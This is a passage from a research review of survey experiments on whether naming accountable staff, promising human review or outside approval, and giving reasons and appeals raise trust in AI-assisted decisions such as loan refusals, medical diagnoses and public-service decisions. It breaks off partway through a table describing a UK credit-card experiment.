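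If the explanation is right, though, naming an accountable party in a letter would help to the extent that the reader takes the name as a sign of competence and integrity. "Our head of lending is responsible for this decision" might suggest both qualities to a customer who respects the bank, but neither to one who has read about the bank being fined.

One result in this study suggests that asking people what they care about can be misleading. In the interviews, 20 of the 21 property owners judged the decision-maker's integrity by the basis for the decision, and they wanted to know which rule they had broken. The researchers therefore expected an AI system that applied explicit rules to score higher for integrity than one that calculated a probability, but the basis for the decision made no measurable difference by itself. However, the people in the experiment were a different group, and few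 of them may ever have had to worry about such a letter.

### Accountability statements by AI companies

Companies that sell AI products often publish statements about their ethics boards and complaint procedures. *The responsibility to inform* (Xu and Dong, 2026) tested such a statement in August 2025 with 270 people in the United States and 275 in China. The researchers invented a company, BrightPathAI, and wrote two versions of a blog post for it. The detailed version described the data behind the product, admitted the product's limitations, linked to user forums, and outlined an independent ethics board and channels for appeal. The vague version praised the product and promised responsible innovation without specifics.

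The outcome was participants' readiness to engage with the company's product, rather than their trust in it or use of it. They answered twelve questions, including whether they understood what the product was for, felt able to benefit from it and were open to learning more.

The detailed post raised readiness in both countries. Xu and Dong estimated how much of this effect passed through three impressions of the company. Together, the three accounted for 0.97 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 1.56 in China. Perceived accountability accounted for 0.26 and 0.39 of those points, about a quarter in each country. More than half passed through the impression that the company gave substantial information. The impression of being invited to take part, through forums and consultations, made no reliable difference.

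These figures reveal little about the effect of an accountability statement alone, because the detailed post included every type of disclosure and the vague one included none. American readers of the detailed post rated the company higher by 1.61 points for information, 1.57 for participation and 1.52 for accountability. Because all three ratings rose together, estimates of their separate effects depend on the statistical model. The accountability measure is also broad. One of its questions is whether the company is forthcoming with information that might damage it, which is closer to candour, or accountability as a virtue, than to being answerable to a forum with the power to ask questions.

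After Xu and Dong controlled for the three impressions, the detailed post had a negative effect of 0.31 points on American readers, though its net effect was still a gain of about 0.66. Perhaps the frank account of the product's limitations put some of them off, as the pessimistic view of disclosure predicts. But the remaining effect in this kind of model can also be negative for purely statistical reasons, and in China it was smaller and not significant.

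*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) estimated separately how different features of a company affect trust. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore rated companies described by five features, and the analysis used 27 ratings from each person. A company that gave full explanations of its technology scored 1.82 points higher than one that gave none. A company that saw the benefits of its technology for society and took customers' feedback into account scored 1.52 points higher than one that did neither. Following international standards instead of the company's own rules added 0.62 points, and following national standards added 0.47.

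None of the five features was an accountable party. Feedback gives customers some voice, and outside standards involve someone other than the company, but neither obliges anyone at the company to answer for a particular harm. The experiment does show how strongly people respond to the mere mention of openness. Participants read that the company provided an explanation but never saw one, and the researchers conclude that explaining the technology publicly seems to give people confidence whether or not they can follow the explanation. A product that coped with a variety of complex situations scored only 0.14 points higher than one that handled standard situations. The gap was probably small partly because the weaker product was still adequate for ordinary use. Even so, a company could raise its ratings much more by promising explanations than by improving its product, so such ratings are poor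 evidence that trust is warranted.

### An actual name on the letter

No published trial appears to have put an accountable person's name, signature or telephone number on a notice of a real AI-assisted decision. The closest evidence comes from general practice and does not involve AI.

In April 2014 the National Health Service in England introduced a named, accountable general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, for every patient aged 75 or over. Practices had to tell these patients by letter or during a consultation. The scheme was meant to help patients see the same doctor more often, stay healthier and need the hospital less. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne et al., 2019) used the records of 139 practices to compare patients who were 75 or over from 2012 to 2016 with patients who stayed under 75 and so were outside the scheme. It measured continuity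 with an index from 0, for no continuity, to 1, for always seeing the same doctor.

Continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among the older patients and from 0.422 to 0.397 among the younger ones. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the two declines differed by 0.005, with a margin of error that included zero. Emergency admissions rose in both groups, but more among the older patients. The scheme may not have caused this larger increase. The study compared the two years before the scheme began with the two years after, so every patient was two years older in the second period, and ageing two years may have worsened the older group's health more.

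Delays in notifying patients do not explain the result, since practices had recorded notifying 65% of eligible patients by July 2014 and 97% by April 2016. But a record of notification does not show that the patient read the letter or remembered the name. The data also did not identify each patient's named doctor, so Tammes and colleagues could measure only whether patients kept seeing the same doctor, not whether that doctor was the named one.

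*Enabling patient–physician continuity in Swedish primary care* found a similar result among patients followed after the onset of their first chronic condition. Those registered with a named GP saw the same doctor more consistently, but the association disappeared after adjustment for patient and practice characteristics.

Both studies measured behaviour, not trust. A patient could trust her named doctor more because of the letter and still see whoever was free. *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*, the plan for another study of the English policy, gives figures from before the scheme had time to work. In 2013/14, among adults in England who had a preferred GP, 31% saw that doctor only some of the time, and 8% never or almost never did. These patients already had a doctor they wanted to rely on but lacked appointments with that doctor, which a letter naming a GP does not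 provide.

The same could easily happen with a loan refusal. Suppose the bank prints the loan officer's name, but the number leads to a call centre or the officer cannot see why the AI system gave a low score. The applicant would have a name but no explanation, and might trust the bank less than if the letter had named nobody. A useful trial would randomly assign refused applicants to receive a letter with a named officer and a direct line, a letter with only a job title, or the ordinary letter. It would record calls, appeals and complaints as well as trust.

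Such a trial would also have to track how the officers behave. Wang and colleagues warn that putting front-line staff at the centre of accountability can make them avoid blame or do as little as possible, and can turn them into scapegoats for systems they do not control. An officer named on every refusal has a reason to check the AI system's score more carefully, but also a reason never to depart from it, because following the score is easier to defend.

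## Experiments on promising human review or outside approval

A bank that prefers not to name anyone on its refusal letters could instead say that a member of staff reviews every AI score, or that an outside body has approved the scoring system. Researchers have tested promises like these more often than naming an accountable party, and have usually found larger effects. But the results vary, and in one case promising human review had a negative effect.

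### Checking a decision and answering for it

A reviewer checks a decision before it takes effect, while an accountable party answers for it afterwards. One person can do both, as the Norwegian prostate patients wanted their doctor to, but the roles can easily fall to different people. For example, a loan officer might check two hundred scores a day and never hear about them again, while the head of lending answers to a regulator for refusals she has never read.

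The phrase "human in the loop" obscures this difference. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that it confuses two kinds of loop. Keeping a colleague in the loop means giving her information, usually without expecting her to act. In the control loops engineers build for remotely operated machines, a person's instructions change what the machine does. A bank that promises a human in the loop may mean only that an officer sees the score.

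A nominal reviewer can even weaken accountability. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies allow agencies to "shirk accountability for any harms that result". They also point out that some protections in the European Union's data protection law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation that adds a token human may owe the applicant less than before. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) shows that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, so the reviewer can become a scapegoat. Even a reviewer with the final say may rely on the system more than she realises, according to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026). That paper also considers whether the person being judged has any room to understand and question the decision, which a promise of review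 does not provide.

Outside approval is further removed from the individual case than human review. A regulator or certifying body examines the system, perhaps years before the applicant applies, and never sees the applicant's file. It can still hold the company that built the system to account, because it can ask questions and withhold approval.

### Choosing between two visits for a rash

The best evidence on how much these promises matter to patients comes from *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026). Starting in December 2024, the researchers asked 3,000 US adults to imagine going to a medical facility with a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth photographs the rash, and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of such visits, all at the same price, chose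 one visit from each pair, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each diagnosis.

The researchers set six features of each visit at random. One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Visit 1 | Visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to train the AI | Disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information |
| How well the AI performs | Outperforms specialists | Matches a general practitioner |
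| Clinician at the visit | Yes | No |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No | Yes |
| Certified by the local hospital | Yes | No |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a famous US medical centre | No | No |

If someone picks visit 1, the researchers record a 1 for that visit and a 0 for the other. To find the effect of a clinician, they compare all the visits that had one with all the visits that did not. Here only visit 1 had a clinician, so this pair adds a 1 to the first group and a 0 to the second. One pair can't show the clinician's effect, since the person may have chosen visit 1 for its better AI. But the study produced 18,000 pairs, and because the features were assigned at random, visits with a clinician had good AI, bad AI and FDA approval about as often as visits without one. Those other influences cancel out, and the difference between the two groups' averages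 is the AMCE for a clinician.

It came to 0.184, or 18.4 percentage points. Since half of all the visits had a clinician, people must have chosen those visits about 59% of the time and the others about 41% of the time. When only one visit in a pair had a clinician, they chose it about 68% of the time. The full results were:

| Feature | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (points) |
|---|---|---|
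| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information on data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
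| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 |

In the example pair, visit 1 gains 13.4 points for its better AI (32.5 minus 19.1), 18.4 for the clinician and 7.8 for the local certificate, and loses 11.1 for lacking FDA approval. The net advantage is 28.5 points. If the effects can be added together, which Bracic and colleagues did not test, nearly four in five people would choose visit 1.

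AI performance mattered most in this study, but in the Danish conjoint experiment by Ploug and colleagues it mattered very little compared with having a physician responsible. Much of this difference arises because only the American study included an AI system that was worse than a doctor. Without that option, moving from an AI that matches a general practitioner to one that beats a specialist is worth 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for a clinician. So people seem to care a great deal about avoiding a bad system, and less about getting an excellent one instead of an adequate one.

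It is harder to say what explains the 18.4 points. In the table, respondents read only that a clinician was "present during the visit". Bracic and colleagues used this to represent a human in the loop, but respondents did not read that the clinician would check the AI's diagnosis or be accountable for it. Some may have wanted a person to talk to. When asked to explain their first choice, 22.7% of respondents mentioned the clinician, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance, and a smaller group mentioned ease or comfort.

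Certification by the local hospital had the smallest effect of the approvals, although it should be the most informative about how the AI works in the building where the patient will use it. Perhaps respondents doubted a hospital's judgement of its own equipment. The Mayo Clinic's approval did as well as the FDA's, even though the clinic has no regulatory power, which suggests that reputation matters as much as authority. The researchers chose the Mayo Clinic for its well-respected name, to represent the national "assurance laboratories" that academic medical centres might run to test AI products. Approval from an unknown laboratory would probably have a smaller effect.

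In another respect, the study may understate the value of approval. Respondents already knew how well each AI performed, so a certificate could tell them little more about its quality. Real patients rarely have that information and would have to rely on the certificate instead. The same may be true of the clinician.

Respondents liked a representative training dataset, but they treated an admission that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy no differently from silence. That is mildly encouraging for honest disclosure in general, although the experiment marked silence with the words "no information received", which a real hospital would not do.

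Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern as choices. The one notable exception was that an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician did, although the two affected choice equally.

### Overseeing decisions by public bodies

In an early online experiment, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested public trust in nursing care plans drawn up with the help of AI, with and without an assurance that humans decide. She concluded in *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021) that the assurance matters for public trust.

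Waldman and Martin varied the promise alongside other features in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). In their study, 294 people in the United States each read 30 short descriptions of a computer program making decisions for a public body, such as which potholes to fix, how to share out school funds, where to send police patrols, which health services patients would receive or which prisoners to parole. Respondents learned that between 10% and 50% of the decisions had been wrong. They then rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100.

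Each description ended in one of three ways: the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, told citizens that a computer program makes the decision, or did neither. Average ratings were 8.9 with the overseer, −3.9 with notice alone and −26.4 with neither. A separate group of 305 people gave similar decisions made by humans an average rating of −8.7.

Adding an overseer to an algorithm that had neither an overseer nor notice raised its rating by about 34 points, while each extra ten percentage points of wrong decisions lowered it by about 11. So people found a program that was wrong 40% of the time but had an overseer roughly as legitimate as one that was wrong 10% of the time and had neither safeguard, even though the second would serve parole applicants much better.

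The description of the overseer was also vague. The researchers' list of wordings called this person a "privacy professional" and did not mention checking individual decisions, changing them or answering for them. Waldman and Martin call this arrangement human-in-the-loop governance, but the description would also fit someone who only read occasional summaries of the decisions. The finding that such a vague promise could outweigh so many errors supports the worry about humanwashing.

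The researchers had expected oversight to help least with the most serious decisions, but it helped most with them. Compared with notice alone, the overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for policing and 13 for health services, but only 2 for potholes, which was not a reliable difference. People apparently want supervision where a mistake would do the most harm. The researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and did not try to make the sample nationally representative. Participants also had to decide for themselves what "legitimate" meant.

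Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, described the human's work much more precisely. Their 1,598 US participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each read about one of four procedures, applied to three tasks: predicting where violent crime would occur, admitting pupils to a school and placing refugees where they were likely to find work. In the first procedure, an official did everything. In the second, a computer program assessed the case, but the official always did a separate analysis before deciding. In the third, the official had the final say but usually relied on the program alone, and only sometimes looked into the case. In the fourth, the program decided and nobody could override it. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7 without learning any outcomes.

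| Procedure | Policing | School places | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Program, and official always analyses the case | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Program, and official sometimes analyses the case | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Program alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

In every setting, participants rated the program with a fully involved official highest and the program alone lowest. The gap was 0.56 points, which is a Cohen's d of about 0.36 if the standard deviation is 1.55, as the researchers assume in their own calculations. Someone who read about the program with a fully involved official had roughly a 60% chance of giving a higher rating than someone who read about the program alone. Even the program alone scored above the midpoint of the scale.

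The third row is the most relevant to humanwashing. An official who could overrule the program but seldom examined a case added 0.20 points over the program alone, and a guarantee that the official would examine every case added a further 0.36. Participants could tell these two arrangements apart because the researchers explained the difference, but few organisations would volunteer that their staff usually go along with the program.

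The procedure people liked best is also the most expensive. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that having an official analyse every case saves no work, which removes one of the main reasons for buying the program.

### When the promise does little, or backfires

British respondents cared much less about human involvement when they had to trade it against other features of an AI system. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,143 UK residents, run in December 2019, on AI systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. Raising the human share of the decision from 0% to 75% made people 4 percentage points more likely to choose a visa system. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% made them 18 points more likely to choose it, and offering an appeal route also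 had a larger effect than human involvement. For parking permits, a larger human share added between 1 and 4 points. Effects on perceived fairness were smaller still.

Horvath and colleagues also predicted that human involvement would make people more forgiving of inaccurate or costly systems. They found little sign of this, apart from some tolerance of higher fees in one of the parking scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the American ratings, in which an overseer made up for a great many mistakes. But even at the lowest level of involvement in the British study, respondents read that "an administrator processes the application", with the computer making 100% of the decision, so they never saw a system with no person in it. It is also unclear what a human making 25% of a decision would do.

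Promises of oversight had almost no effect on trust in Belgium. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, presented two survey experiments on federal government projects that used AI to spot road damage, detect tax fraud and track crowds at events. All participants read a description of the projects that mentioned experts' doubts about privacy and about whether the systems could be explained. Some then also read about safeguards. In the first experiment, these included supervision by independent data lawyers, a promise that decisions would always be explainable, and limits on the data used. In the second, they included checks for discrimination, secure records of who had accessed the data, and a promise that civil servants who understood AI would thoroughly evaluate its output before any final decision.

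That is a fuller promise of human review than the one Waldman and Martin tested, yet it made little difference. There were hints that the texts on discrimination and data security helped slightly, but these did not hold up. People's existing views predicted their answers much better than the texts did. Those who worried about privacy or felt discriminated against trusted the projects less. Past experience was a common theme in the open comments, which the researchers charted for 891 people in the first experiment and 597 in the second. One person complained that automatic processes "make you guilty until proven innocent" after losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date with their mother's.

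Interviews by the same team help explain this. Officials believed they could earn trust by making each project legally and technically sound. Campaign groups hardly looked at individual projects and judged them by what they knew of government AI in general, especially past scandals. Kleizen and colleagues conclude that ethical safeguards may be worth having because they prevent new scandals, but that governments should not expect quick gains in trust from announcing them.

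Human involvement reduced approval of the decision in a study of quarantine in China. *Power in the Loop*, a conference abstract from August 2026, examines the Health Code, which combined automated assessments of people's Covid-19 risk with the discretion of local officials. Respondents considered a decision to quarantine them when they were confident they posed no risk. They were less likely to call it reasonable if officials had been involved in the final decision than if a big-data model had made it alone. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

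Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see the automated system as more legitimate, while Communist Party members leaned towards human involvement. The researchers think the first groups expect officials to treat them worse than others, and party members expect discretion to work in their favour. The abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so it deserves less weight than the full papers. It also describes legitimacy in terms of behaviour (willingness to express discontent), but it reports opinions about whether a decision was reasonable.

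A second possible reason for the result, which the abstract does not discuss, is that people may judge an official who reviews a case and lets an error stand more harshly than the model that made the error, because the official has failed to do a job. The decision in this scenario was wrong, at least in the respondent's eyes. Waldman and Martin found something similar in the United States, where each ten-point increase in mistakes lowered the legitimacy of human decision-makers by about 15 points and that of algorithms by about 11. If this explanation is right, a promise of human review could raise trust when people read it but make them angrier when they find that the reviewer missed something.

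### Why the results differ

People favor human review partly because they expect it to be more accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected the program plus a fully involved official to be the most accurate of the four procedures (5.20 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 for the official alone and 4.83 for the program alone). Holding these accuracy ratings constant removed most of that procedure's lead in fairness over the official alone, but left the fairness penalty for full automation about the same. People seem to welcome a computer beside an official because they think two assessments are better than one, but they seem to dislike removing the official for some other reason. This may resemble the Norwegian patients' wish for an accountable doctor, which also had reasons other than accuracy, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not ask about accountability.

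The belief that human review makes AI decisions more accurate is often mistaken. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when the human was the stronger of the two and hurt when the AI was. A reviewer may therefore be least useful where the AI is good, which is where a bank or hospital would be most confident about using it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland, in which human monitoring made people more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

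Prior trust in the human, rather than accuracy, probably explains why the promise works for doctors and fails for quarantine officials. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing scenario, a police officer deciding alone scored no better than a computer deciding alone (4.51 and 4.50), whereas a school admissions board scored clearly higher than the computer. The researchers suspect that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black Americans preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black members. These results make it less likely that the Chinese finding is peculiar to authoritarian government. Promising human involvement will do little to reassure people who expect the human to be prejudiced.

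But trust in the institution as a whole is too crude a measure, since the quarantine result held after controlling for trust in government. People may instead be responding to how they expect to fare when an official has discretion over their own case. Horvath and colleagues found weak evidence of this in Britain. When councils had wide discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred to limit the human share of the decision to 25%, although the differences were only a few points.

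Results also depend on which alternatives a study offers. Every visit in Bracic and colleagues' study involved AI, so a clinician could only be an addition. Kirchberger's American survey also offered a doctor without AI, and very few respondents then preferred a doctor who reviews what AI has decided. People can see the same arrangement as adding a doctor to AI, which they welcome, or as adding AI to a doctor, which they don't. Medical advice labelled as coming from both is ambiguous in the same way. Waldman and Martin's study made the presence of an overseer stand out, because its weakest version stated outright that the organisation provided no oversight and each person rated 30 versions in a row.

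Kleizen and colleagues gave each Belgian participant one version of the text, and the control group read nothing about whether humans were involved. Many people in that group may have assumed that civil servants would look at the results anyway, so telling them would have added little. This is closer to the situation of someone who gets a refusal letter from a bank. She sees only that letter, can't compare the bank with one that has no human review, and may assume that an officer read her application. Adding a sentence about human review would therefore probably have an effect closer to the Belgian result than to the American ones. In at least one experiment with a loan scenario, human oversight made no difference.

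The sentence about human review might matter more to an applicant who already knows that a computer scored her, because she can no longer assume that a person was involved. She still couldn't find out whether the officer analysed her case or simply approved the score. If one bank's staff examined every refusal and another's examined almost none, both banks could print the same sentence and gain the same trust from anyone who had only the letter to go on.

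## Experiments on giving reasons and a right to appeal

When a bank promises human review, a refused applicant has to take its word for it. If the bank also gives its reasons and a right to appeal, she can check the decision and challenge it. She needs both, because she can't argue against a refusal without knowing what the bank based it on. European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Researchers have tested reasons and appeals in experiments on loans, credit cards, court cases and nursery places, but they have usually measured perceived fairness or legitimacy, and rarely trust.

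### A loan refusal with and without an appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the bank's letter, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They recruited 267 people with good English through Prolific. Each read about Kim, who applied online for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday and was rejected by email a few hours later. Everyone saw which information the bank had asked for, such as income, credit score and employment status.

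The researchers then varied three other things at random. Half the participants also saw how much each piece of information had counted for or against Kim, and what changes would have led to approval. Half read that the process was fully automated, and the other half that a bank employee checked the decision whenever the algorithm's confidence was low. Some participants read that Kim could not appeal. Others read that Kim could object and add information, and that the same system would reconsider. The rest read that Kim could ask a person who had not been involved to make a new decision from the original information.

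Explanations raised informational fairness, the sense that the bank told Kim enough. The published statistics imply a Cohen's d of about 1.1, so a reader of the explained refusal had roughly a 77% chance of giving a higher rating than a reader of the unexplained one. A right to appeal raised procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the variation that remained after removing the effects of the other factors. These effects did not depend on whether Kim wanted a house or a holiday.

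Both effects partly reflect the wording of the questions. People who had just read an explanation were asked whether the bank had explained itself. Of the seven questions on procedural fairness, the appeal had by far its largest effect on the one about whether Kim could get the decision corrected. Other ratings rose less. On a scale from −3 to +3, ratings of whether Kim had a voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose from −1.69 to between −1.2 and −1.3. Even with an appeal, participants on average disagreed that Kim had much say. Tyler's principle of voice applies before a decision, but Kim could appeal only afterwards.

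Participants rated the decision 0.87 points fairer overall for each extra point they gave it on procedural fairness, but only 0.27 points fairer for each extra point on informational fairness. This suggests that an appeal raises ratings of overall fairness more than an explanation does, though these are only correlations between the same people's answers.

In Kim's experiment, human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. With 267 people, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.24, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the 0.36 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for an official who analyses every case. Kim's bank employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure, which is more like their official who sometimes looked into a case. That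 official added only about 0.13, so the two experiments don't really conflict.

Participants favoured human involvement more in their written comments than in their ratings. Seventy-five of the 267 asked for more of it, whichever version they had read. Forty-seven said that leaving humans out speeds up the process, so that Kim, the loan applicant, can look elsewhere sooner.

### An appeal helps most after bad news

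Kim was always refused, so the experiment can't show whether an appeal also matters to people who get what they wanted. Martin and Waldman varied the decision's outcome. They ran nine surveys of US adults on Mechanical Turk, each with 384 to 538 people, about algorithmic decisions by firms. The decisions were about adverts, song suggestions, video takedowns, hiring and insurance claims, but not loans. Participants rated each decision's legitimacy on a slider from −100 to +100, as in the same researchers' study of public bodies.

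In four of the surveys, each description also mentioned a safeguard. In one of these, which left out the outcome, an appeal to a review board scored 4.5 points higher than simply notifying people that a computer program had made the decision. An annual outside audit scored 3.0 points lower than notice, a professional hired to oversee the decision 6.5 lower, and an impact assessment 6.6 lower. Martin and Waldman had expected every safeguard to help, and more robust ones to help more. The overseer's result is especially odd because a similar overseer scored about 13 points higher than notice in their study of public bodies. People may expect less of an overseer who is paid by a company.

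The gain from an appeal depended heavily on the result:

| Result for the person affected | No safeguard mentioned | Appeal available | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33.2 | 35.8 | 2.6 |
| Bad | −4.1 | 17.9 | 22.0 |

The gain of 2.6 points for good results was too small for the researchers to count as an effect. After a bad result, the appeal made up 22 points of the 37-point gap between good and bad results, but that figure may overstate its effect. The two columns appear to come from separate surveys of 417 and 500 people, so part of the gain could come from differences between the samples or from mentioning any safeguard at all. In the second survey, an appeal added 8.3 points more than notice did, averaged over good and bad results.

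A right to appeal did not make up for the use of race in a decision. When participants read that the decision was partly based on race, a bad result with an appeal scored −33, far below the −4 for a bad result with no appeal and no mention of race. Even a good result scored −34 if race had played a part and there was no appeal. Martin and Waldman conclude that lawmakers should consider limiting the data algorithms may use, rather than relying on procedure alone. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants trust to be warranted, because an appeal did not make participants overlook the use of race. But participants were told about it, and a refused applicant would rarely find out.

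Appeals don't always improve perceptions. Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several designs for appealing platforms' decisions, and Yurrita and colleagues report that none of them made people see the process as fairer. One possible reason is that people already have opinions about large platforms, as the Belgian participants did about their government, whereas nobody had past experience with Kim's bank.

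### Who should hear the appeal

Lyons and colleagues (2022) compared ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision, and the two kinds of appeal offered to Kim follow options they defined. Such comparisons can show which appeal people prefer, but not whether offering one makes the original decision seem fairer. Kim's case included a version with no appeal, so it can show both.

Both types of appeal scored higher than no appeal on overall procedural fairness, with no reliable difference between them. Appeal to a new person scored higher than the other type only on the question about ethics, and this difference remained when an employee oversaw the original decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may have moral reasons for wanting a human in the review, and that having a human at the first stage does not replace this.

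However, Kim could add information only in the appeal to the same system, not in the appeal to a new person. An applicant whose credit file contains a mistake would want to add information, while one who thinks a machine should not judge her at all would want a new person. These advantages may have cancelled out in the averages. A bank could also let a new person consider new information, which might work better than either appeal, but the experiment did not test this.

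People also see some value in a hearing before a machine. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 US adults to read about John, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. His request was always denied. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing first, and whether it was possible to see how each factor had affected the decision. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case.

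| Change | Effect on fairness, 2020 (points out of 7) | Effect on fairness, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the larger experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness by about 0.58 points, the same amount that using an algorithm lowered it. People therefore saw an algorithm that offered both as roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who offered both would still be seen as fairer.

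The effects are small. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the effect of a hearing was d = 0.16. A participant who read that John got a hearing had about a 55% chance of giving a higher rating than one who read that he didn't. The hearing added 0.36 points for a human judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The fairness gap seemed to depend more on how accurate and thorough people thought the decision-maker was than on whether John had a voice or the decision-maker understood him. That would fit with people accepting a hearing from a machine as long as they believe it uses what they say. The researchers told participants that it did, but a real applicant speaking into a bank's computer would have to judge that for herself.

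### Reasons with and without content

Participants were told that anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered in John's understandable decision, but they were not shown the result. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed people the reasons. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population on age, gender and education. Each read three official decisions, one on moving an asylum seeker closer to his sister, one on a nursery place and one on admission to a master's course.

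In the nursery case, a local authority wrote to a mother to say that it could not offer her child a place at a bilingual nursery. The letter had five versions:

1. It gave no reason.
2. It said only that places were allocated under "the applicable regulations".
3. It described the general criteria, such as the capacity of the nurseries and their distance from home.
4. It gave the criteria and added that she could have received an offer if she had considered nurseries further away.
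5. It gave the criteria and added that the nurseries she had chosen currently had no places.

Half the participants saw letters with a human signature, and the other half saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was entirely automated. The fairness score is the average of participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how fair the decision was and how fairly the person was treated. The table shows how much each kind of reason added to this score, across all three cases, compared with giving no reason.

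| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. Without reasons, people rated the automated decisions 0.58 points lower than the human ones. When the letter explained why the application had failed, the gap fell to about 0.2. The published significance tests imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for a single case, so the gain of 1.22 is a d of about 0.7, a much larger effect than that of John's hearing.

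The second version of the letter says that the authority followed the rules, which the law already requires and which tells the mother nothing about her case. Yet that sentence produced nearly half the gain of full reasons when a human decided, and about a quarter when the process was automated. For university admissions decided by a human, individual reasons did no better than that sentence. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving any reason at all. The researchers also did not vary whether the reasons were true, so a bank that made up a plausible explanation might gain as much as one that told the truth.

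The two kinds of individual reason did about equally well overall, but in the nursery case people preferred an explanation that there were no places to one that said what the mother could have done differently. Perhaps the second explanation sounded like blame. Loan applicants might react the same way to hearing that they would have been approved with a higher income, even though that information could help them next time.

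### Liking an explanation and spotting a mistake

An appeal is of little use to applicants who can't tell when a refusal is wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell, in an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. They recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, with about the same median age and ethnic mix as the country. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five credit card decisions, chose whether to accept or challenge each one, and earned money for each correct answer.

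The letters, which appear in full in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), are more complete than many real ones. Every letter said that an algorithm had helped to assess the application but would never reject one by itself, and that the applicant could challenge the decision by giving a valid reason. Only the explanation varied between letters.

The control group saw a table of all the data the bank held on the applicant, next to the average for past applicants, with no indication of how the algorithm had used it. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it had helped or hurt. A third group saw those factors plus the averages and the sources of the data. A fourth group saw all of that plus the exact rule, for example that the bank approves people with no recent debt collections and no late payments.

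Two of the five decisions were correct, one an approval and one a refusal. The other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the bank's data included a debt collection that had never happened. In another, the algorithm looked only at debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it did not consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

| | All the data (control) | Factors used | Factors and data | Factors, data and rule |
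|---|---|---|---|---|
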